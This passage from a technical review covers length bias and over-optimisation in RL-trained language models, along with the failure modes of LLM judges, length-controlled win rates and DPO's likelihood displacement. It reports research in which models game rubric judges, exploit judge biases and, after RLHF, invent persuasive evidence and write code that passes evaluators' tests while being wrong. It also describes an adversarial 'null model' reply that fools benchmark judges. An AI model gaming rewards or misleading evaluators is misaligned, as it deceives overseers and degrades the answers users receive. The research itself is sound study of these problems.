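When a program checks the answer, extra tokens increase reward only by making a correct answer more likely, so this kind of growth can be useful. Liu, Yin and colleagues removed GSPO's length bias by multiplying each response's loss by its length. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then wrote 11,014 tokens on average instead of 6,757, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.7% to 83.6%. The difficulty of the training problems also affects response length. Under ordinary GSPO, the vision-language model's answers shrank on its original dataset but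 grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems.

Reasoning can also be needlessly long when the model isn't exploiting the reward. In Li and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500 from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. With GR3, the model reached 94.0% using 1,764 tokens. On the harder AIME 2024, where the model initially wrote over 13,000 tokens per problem, both methods shortened its answers and raised accuracy, and GR3 produced the larger change in each.

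In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for the point at which more reasoning stops helping. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths, then compared accuracy with average length. In many cases accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems at about 6,600 tokens when trained with a penalty, but 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens when trained without one. However, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

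Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. It was correct more often as reasoning grew longer, even where single-answer accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Longer reasoning also made individual attempts stray from the most common answer more often. A developer who takes a majority vote over many attempts may therefore benefit from longer reasoning than one who uses a single attempt.

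## Checking whether higher scores mean better answers

Most of the win rates in the experiments above came from language models acting as judges. If a judge gives higher scores to longer answers, as many reward models do, a policy that has only learned to write more will gain both reward in training and win rate in testing. The higher win rate then looks like independent confirmation of the higher reward. This is a practical worry, since PPO with a reward for length alone did about as well with such judges as PPO with a learned reward model. Gold reward models, which replace human raters in controlled experiments, can have the same bias.

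Suppose the log-odds that a judge chooses an answer equal its lead in quality plus a bonus of 0.4 if it is longer. A policy whose answers are always longer but no better then wins $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%, of its comparisons. If training had lowered the quality of its answers by 0.2, it would still win 55%. Unless we know roughly how large the bonus is, a win rate above 50% doesn't show that the answers improved.

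### How a language model judges a pair of answers

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical automatic benchmark, AlpacaEval. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. It reads each instruction with the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline would score 50% against itself.

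The answers are shown in random order because judges can favour whichever comes first or last. Repeating the same test doesn't expose this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, even though its verdicts were nearly identical on repeated runs.

Judge models also agree less with people than with an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, and 0.49 on MT-Bench, whose labels are experts' preferences. Some of the difference probably comes from experts disagreeing with one another, but most chat benchmarks try to measure preferences.

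### Measuring verbosity bias

An early experiment in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to the same creative prompt. When the word counts differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers then compared GPT-4's choices with people's to test for bias.

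The same ambiguity affects newer results. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The judges included GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the summarisers. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers had the models revise each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary won 57%.

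By then the winners were only about one word longer on average, which is unlikely to have swayed a judge. Some of the remaining 57%, and perhaps some of the original 74%, therefore probably reflects something correlated with length, such as which model wrote the summary. The judges also became unreliable when lengths were nearly equal. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

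A cleaner test is to lengthen an answer while trying not to improve it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of pairs where the judge picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter one. A second set of pairs presented the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose.

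| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, neither negative score is clearly different from zero. On 25 further pairs, where the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the two judges with negative scores don't simply prefer short answers. The judges' preference for markdown was mostly larger than their preference for length, and people shared little of it. On a sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

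Stronger judges may be less biased towards padded answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and found that verbosity bias was 0.547 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was never above 0.011. Those judges included all five of Soumik's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored +0.40 on the expanded answers, had a correlation of 0.0025. The disagreement therefore most likely comes from the tests. MT-Bench pairs come from different models and often differ considerably in quality, which can outweigh a judge's length bias, whereas Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length. A comparison between a policy and its own earlier version may be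 closer to Soumik's case, so a near-zero correlation on MT-Bench is only weak evidence that such a comparison is free of length bias.

The correlations are also oddly small. Even with all 2,391 of the benchmark's comparisons, chance would typically produce values of a similar size or larger. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single set of judging instructions.

### The length-controlled win rate

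Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The $\tanh$ function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, and $\gamma_x$ is estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. The other three coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

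The length-controlled win rate then sets the middle term to zero:

$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

In a simplified example that ignores differences between instructions, a model has $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 1$. On three prompts, its answers are longer than the baseline's by zero, one and two standard deviations. The regression predicts win probabilities of 40%, 59% and 64%, an average of 54%, so the model appears to beat the baseline. Setting the length term to zero makes all three probabilities 40%, so the length-controlled win rate is also 40%.

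To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers.

| | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Standard: raw | Standard: adjusted | Verbose: raw | Verbose: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
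| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, and the adjustment cut this to about 10. Even after the adjustment, Claude 2.1 gained five points from writing in more detail, which could be leftover bias or could mean the extra detail helped.

The adjustment also brought the ranking closer to people's votes. Across 38 models on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). GPT-4's June 2023 version, which gave short answers, climbed 20 places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most. One that combined DPO with best-of-16 fell eight places, as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues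 consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

The correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted one of 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi$ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, more than three times the raw rate.

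The formula has another weakness that matters for preference training. It estimates $\phi$ from how much more often a single model wins when its answer is relatively long. If training makes every answer much longer than the baseline's, the $\tanh$ term is close to 1 on every prompt, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. The penalty on $\phi$ then makes the regression attribute more of the wins to strength. A policy that is verbose on every prompt may therefore keep part of its unearned advantage after the adjustment.

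### Style control on human-voted leaderboards

The problem remains when people do the judging. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that people favoured longer answers slightly more than language-model judges did. Developers can also tune a model to win people's votes. According to Chatbot Arena's operators, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 without making clear enough that it was "customized" to suit human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version and said they would add the public version to the Arena.

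Arena had introduced its own correction in August 2024, prompted by the question of why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, adds style to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\cdot z_{AB}\big)$$

The $s$ terms are the models' strengths, and $z_{AB}$ contains the style differences between the two answers, such as normalised difference in length and difference in markdown use. The regression estimates the style coefficients $\gamma$ along with the strengths, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone. Correcting for length and markdown changed the ranking.

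Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, this one estimates the effect of length from votes on all models together. It can therefore correct for length even when a model is always verbose, because votes on other models show how much voters reward length. But it has to assume that length has the same effect on votes for every model.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added the number of emoji and the answer's emotional tone, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. Scale AI's leaderboard also corrects for how long an answer takes to load, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

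### Whether the adjustment removes real quality

Like the regression for correcting reward models, these adjustments can't separate useful text from padding. If a model writes more on hard prompts and wins there because it explains the steps, the regression attributes those wins to length and removes their effect from the score. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tone, because their data are observational and cheerful answers may also be better.

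Correcting the automatic judge's scores for length brought them into closer agreement with Chatbot Arena votes, which is the best reply to the concern that the correction removes quality people value. Those votes had not been corrected for length, and Arena's users somewhat favour longer answers, so agreement should have fallen if the correction had mostly removed such quality. The increase suggests that the automatic judge favoured length more than people did, and that the correction mostly removed this excess.

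But this evidence comes from ranking dozens of models from different developers. It is less informative about one policy before and after training, where a change in length may be the main effect of training. A length-controlled win rate also measures something different from a raw one. It estimates which model writes better at a given length, while a user deciding between two models cares about the answers as they are. When the two figures disagree, as they did for the 4-billion-parameter model in Li and colleagues' GRPO experiments, reporting only one would hide useful information.

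### A constant answer that beat real models

Correcting for length protects against only one way of raising a judge's score without giving better answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. They designed the reply to confuse the judge, without using the benchmarks' instructions. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

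Length control raised the null model's win rate above its raw 76.9% because the model's text was short. Constant text that merely contained self-praise or a request for a high score won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment shows that a judge's score can be completely unrelated to quality, even when the judge usually does well. However, the high win rate required a deliberate attack, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

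### Judges and rubrics as the training reward

The risk is greater when a judge supplies the reward, because the policy then has thousands of training steps in which to find out what the judge will accept. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as mentioning a drug's side effects. A language model marks each criterion as met ($s_k = 1$) or not ($s_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

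$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Splitting a judgement into explicit criteria lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no answer key. It might also reduce the effect of a grader's general preference for longer answers.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

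A constant difference in strictness could explain the gap between the judges but not why their scores moved in opposite directions. The curves look much like those that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. Yang and colleagues note that the divergence could still be due to the stronger judge's own errors changing as the policy did. But the policy's outputs also became less varied and more like templates, as one would expect if it had found shortcuts.

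Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, the same ones for every answer in a GRPO group, so that no single criterion is a fixed target. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science, but barely changed the peak scores. The ordinary science run had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have given a score ten points higher than training on with the remedy. However, finding that point requires a stronger judge, and Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

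A better training judge reduces the problem but doesn't end it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers on the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had started marking as met since the last checkpoint and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

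This share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It stayed between 15% and 28% with GPT-OSS-120B, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or mentioned a related topic instead of making the specific claim.

The policies trained with the better judge still had a problem that accurate grading could not fix. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

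The rubrics are a plausible cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew much longer during training and made more factual claims, including more false ones. A rubric can therefore encourage length even if the judge doesn't prefer long answers, because each additional sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. The evidence for this is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each setting only once.

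They did find a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers were without it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as though it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the weak judge, the training reward did not show when the panel's scores had peaked, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

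Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge to find out what makes a bias easy to exploit (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy received the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 if its answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to use the feature, probably because its answers hardly ever contained it.

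The policy exploited a feature sooner when that feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began around step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly associated with success, and around step 478 for self-praise, which was associated with failure. Wang and colleagues didn't test a bias towards length, but longer answers are often better early in training, so a policy should start exploiting length early.

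Scoring a policy with a second judge may not reveal that its answers have got worse. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7% on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% for the policy trained without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

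### When people approve of wrong answers

These experiments used another language model as the independent measure of quality. People can also judge answers, but they may approve ones that are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

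The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The researchers then hired 35 people to check answers to the questions, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience to check the programs, with ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

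| | Questions, ratings of arguments | Questions, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so little of the extra approval came from more correct answers. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, a trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, even though it failed the evaluator's first one.

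The question task was very hard for the evaluators, with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Even before the model was trained, they misjudged more than 40% of answers, when guessing would have led to 50%. They might have done much better with an hour for each answer. Time pressure explains the programming results less fully, because evaluators could run the code and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, yet still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

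The same kind of problem occurred in a deployed model, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. Its reward included user ratings, which recorded whether people liked an answer at the time. The trials before release measured the same thing, so they were not an independent check on the ratings.

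## How direct methods over-optimise without a separate reward model

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues tested whether quality also rises and then falls under DPO, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to summarise from examples, then trained it for one pass over the pairs with one of the three losses. They repeated this for seven values of $\beta$ and tested four checkpoints from partway through each run. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies' summaries of 256 unseen posts against the summaries in the dataset.

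For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. A lower $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference, and beyond some distance, moving further made its summaries worse. The same pattern appeared within individual runs. With loose KL budgets, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse while KL kept rising. They had not yet trained on any pair twice, so repeated passes over the data can't be the cause.

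IPO kept the policy closer to the reference at the same $\beta$, and the largest model over-optimised little or not at all when trained with it. This fits the argument for IPO's squared loss, which penalises margins that grow too wide. SLiC's loss does not penalise them, and SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. It moved much further from the reference policy, and its win rate never got high and began to decline almost at once. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference under reinforcement learning, but they kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy. In a direct method the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model, and small reward models over-optimise sooner.

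Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning to these results, using win rate as the gold reward. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the form of the law for best-of-$n$, did about equally well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but they don't distinguish between the two laws. A win rate from 256 prompts also has a standard error of about three percentage points. DPO and SLiC produced a similar rise and fall with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

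### Training metrics that miss the peak

Developers cannot reliably find the peak by checking how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred answer higher. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it vanished among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful.

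Accuracy depends on answers in the dataset, while win rate depends on answers the policy writes. A policy can rank the dataset's pairs correctly and still move much of its probability to other answers.

### Many policies fit the same comparisons

A small example, adapted from Rafailov and colleagues, shows how little the comparisons determine. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Two raters compared A with B and disagreed, and nobody judged C. Because the reference policy is uniform, the DPO loss averaged over the two labels is

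$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\right)$$

It is lowest whenever $\pi(A) = \pi(B)$, whatever the probability of C.

| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.693 | 0.99 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the last policy gives C an implicit reward that is $0.1 \times \log 98 \approx 0.46$ higher than A's or B's, although no comparison supports this difference. PPO would also use an extrapolated reward for C, but its KL penalty would be computed on the policy's own outputs, including C.

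The same reasoning extends to real datasets. Each comparison can be represented as a list of numbers, one for every possible response, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends on the policy only through the products of these lists with the policy's log-ratios. A dataset with 92,000 pairs supplies at most 92,000 such constraints, far fewer than the number of possible responses. Any change to the log-ratios that preserves every product also preserves the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under conditions that conflicting labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to unseen responses.

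The problem persists even when labels are consistent. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed a dataset in which every response appears in just one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. In this setting, the loss keeps falling as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero. The preferred responses need only keep some probability, however small, so the policy can assign nearly all its probability to responses outside the dataset. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies minimise the loss.

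Neither proof shows that training would find these policies. In the example above, if each response has its own parameter, nothing in gradient descent favours C. The reference policy already minimises the loss, so training would leave it unchanged. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) make a related objection to one earlier proof of DPO's failure, because that proof relies on training to change parameters for which it has no samples.

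In a neural network, however, responses share parameters. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. The network learned first from three example sequences, then from a single preference pair. Under all three losses, it shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the pair often became less likely. Repeating the DPO run gave quite different results, as expected if the loss does not determine where the probability goes.

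Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a mechanism at the level of single tokens. One can read a DPO policy's logits, divided by no more than a constant, as estimates of the reward that follows each choice of token. The value of a partly written answer is then

$$V = \beta\log\sum_{v} e^{Q(v)/\beta}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the estimate for next token $v$. The sum includes tokens that never followed that text in the data. As $\beta$ falls, $V$ approaches the largest single estimate, so one overestimated token can inflate the value of everything leading up to it. This would explain why a low $\beta$ does more harm, but they did not test it separately.

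Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild assumptions, minimising any loss of this family cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is weak without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already optimal. When the policy equals the reference, the log-ratios are zero, and almost any set of labels lets training lower the loss by moving them away from zero. PPO shares this weakness because it optimises the same KL-regularised objective. The exact solution of that objective reweights the responses to every prompt whose responses differ in reward.

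### Why preferred answers become less likely

DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls on test pairs as well as training pairs, so the effect is not limited to memorised examples.

Part of the fall is unavoidable in the usual procedure. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first. If it then matches their distribution, the average log-ratio on preferred answers is

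$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This starts at zero and can only fall, however the policy changes. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates first rose as it fell, then declined. A falling probability therefore doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single small gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. A preferred answer can therefore lose probability once the implicit reward overestimates how often that answer wins.

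Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, a model must agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

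| Model | Preferred token over rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Contrary or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, such as lowercase "yes", which did no harm. The damage occurred when the two answers in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

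This happens because of how the network's final layer computes logits. The model computes a hidden vector $h$ from the text so far, and each token's logit is the dot product of $h$ with that token's vector $W$. Raising the preferred token's logit relative to the rejected one's pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. For similar tokens, this subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, including the meaning that made the preferred answer right.

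Suppose the vectors are $(-1, 0)$ for No, $(-2, 1)$ for Never and $(1, 0)$ for Yes. The difference between No and Never is $(1, -1)$. Adding this difference to $h$ changes the logits by −1 for No, −3 for Never and +1 for Yes. If the three tokens began with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they end at 0.52, 0.01 and 0.48. The ratio of No to Never is now far larger, as the loss requires, but all the probability they lost has gone to Yes. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which this example holds fixed.

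For longer answers the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

and their theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability when the score is high. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by a language model. Subsets with higher scores always produced larger falls, and on those with low scores the preferred answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts differences in the wording, predicted nothing useful.

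### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Razin and colleagues next looked for harm in a realistic task, training models to refuse unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model, labelled refusals as preferable to compliance, and used a small reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Both also refused less often on test prompts.

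For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As refusals became less likely, some of their probability shifted to harmful answers. Sampling the pairs from the model itself did not prevent this and may have contributed, because a model that already refuses most of the time tends to produce two similar refusals.

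Removing pairs whose two answers were highly similar worked best. Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of more varied, human-labelled answers. The refusal experiment is a severe case because its data contained only refusals and failures to refuse. DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement in that setting must usually be benign.

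### Chi-squared regularisation

Choosing better pairs leaves the loss as it is. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change it, on the grounds that KL divergence measures the wrong kind of distance. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. Writing $e(y)$ for the error on response $y$, its average size under another policy is

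$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The coefficient $C_\pi$ equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence from the reference. KL gives no comparable bound. If a policy gives half its answers to a response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, its KL is only about 4 nats, but $C_\pi$ is about 2,500. Its average reward error can then be 50 times as large as the reference policy's.

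Their method, $\chi$PO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The derivation of DPO goes through as before, except that the ratio itself now joins its logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right)\right], \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

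They also clip the difference inside $\sigma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most a factor on the order of $1 + 1/\beta = 11$, compared with about 22,000 for DPO.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a dataset that contains no information about two rare responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Each rare response has a reference probability of 0.005. One has a true reward of 1 and the other of 0, but the fitted reward has them the wrong way round. All remaining responses have a reward of 0. These are the results of working through their formulas:

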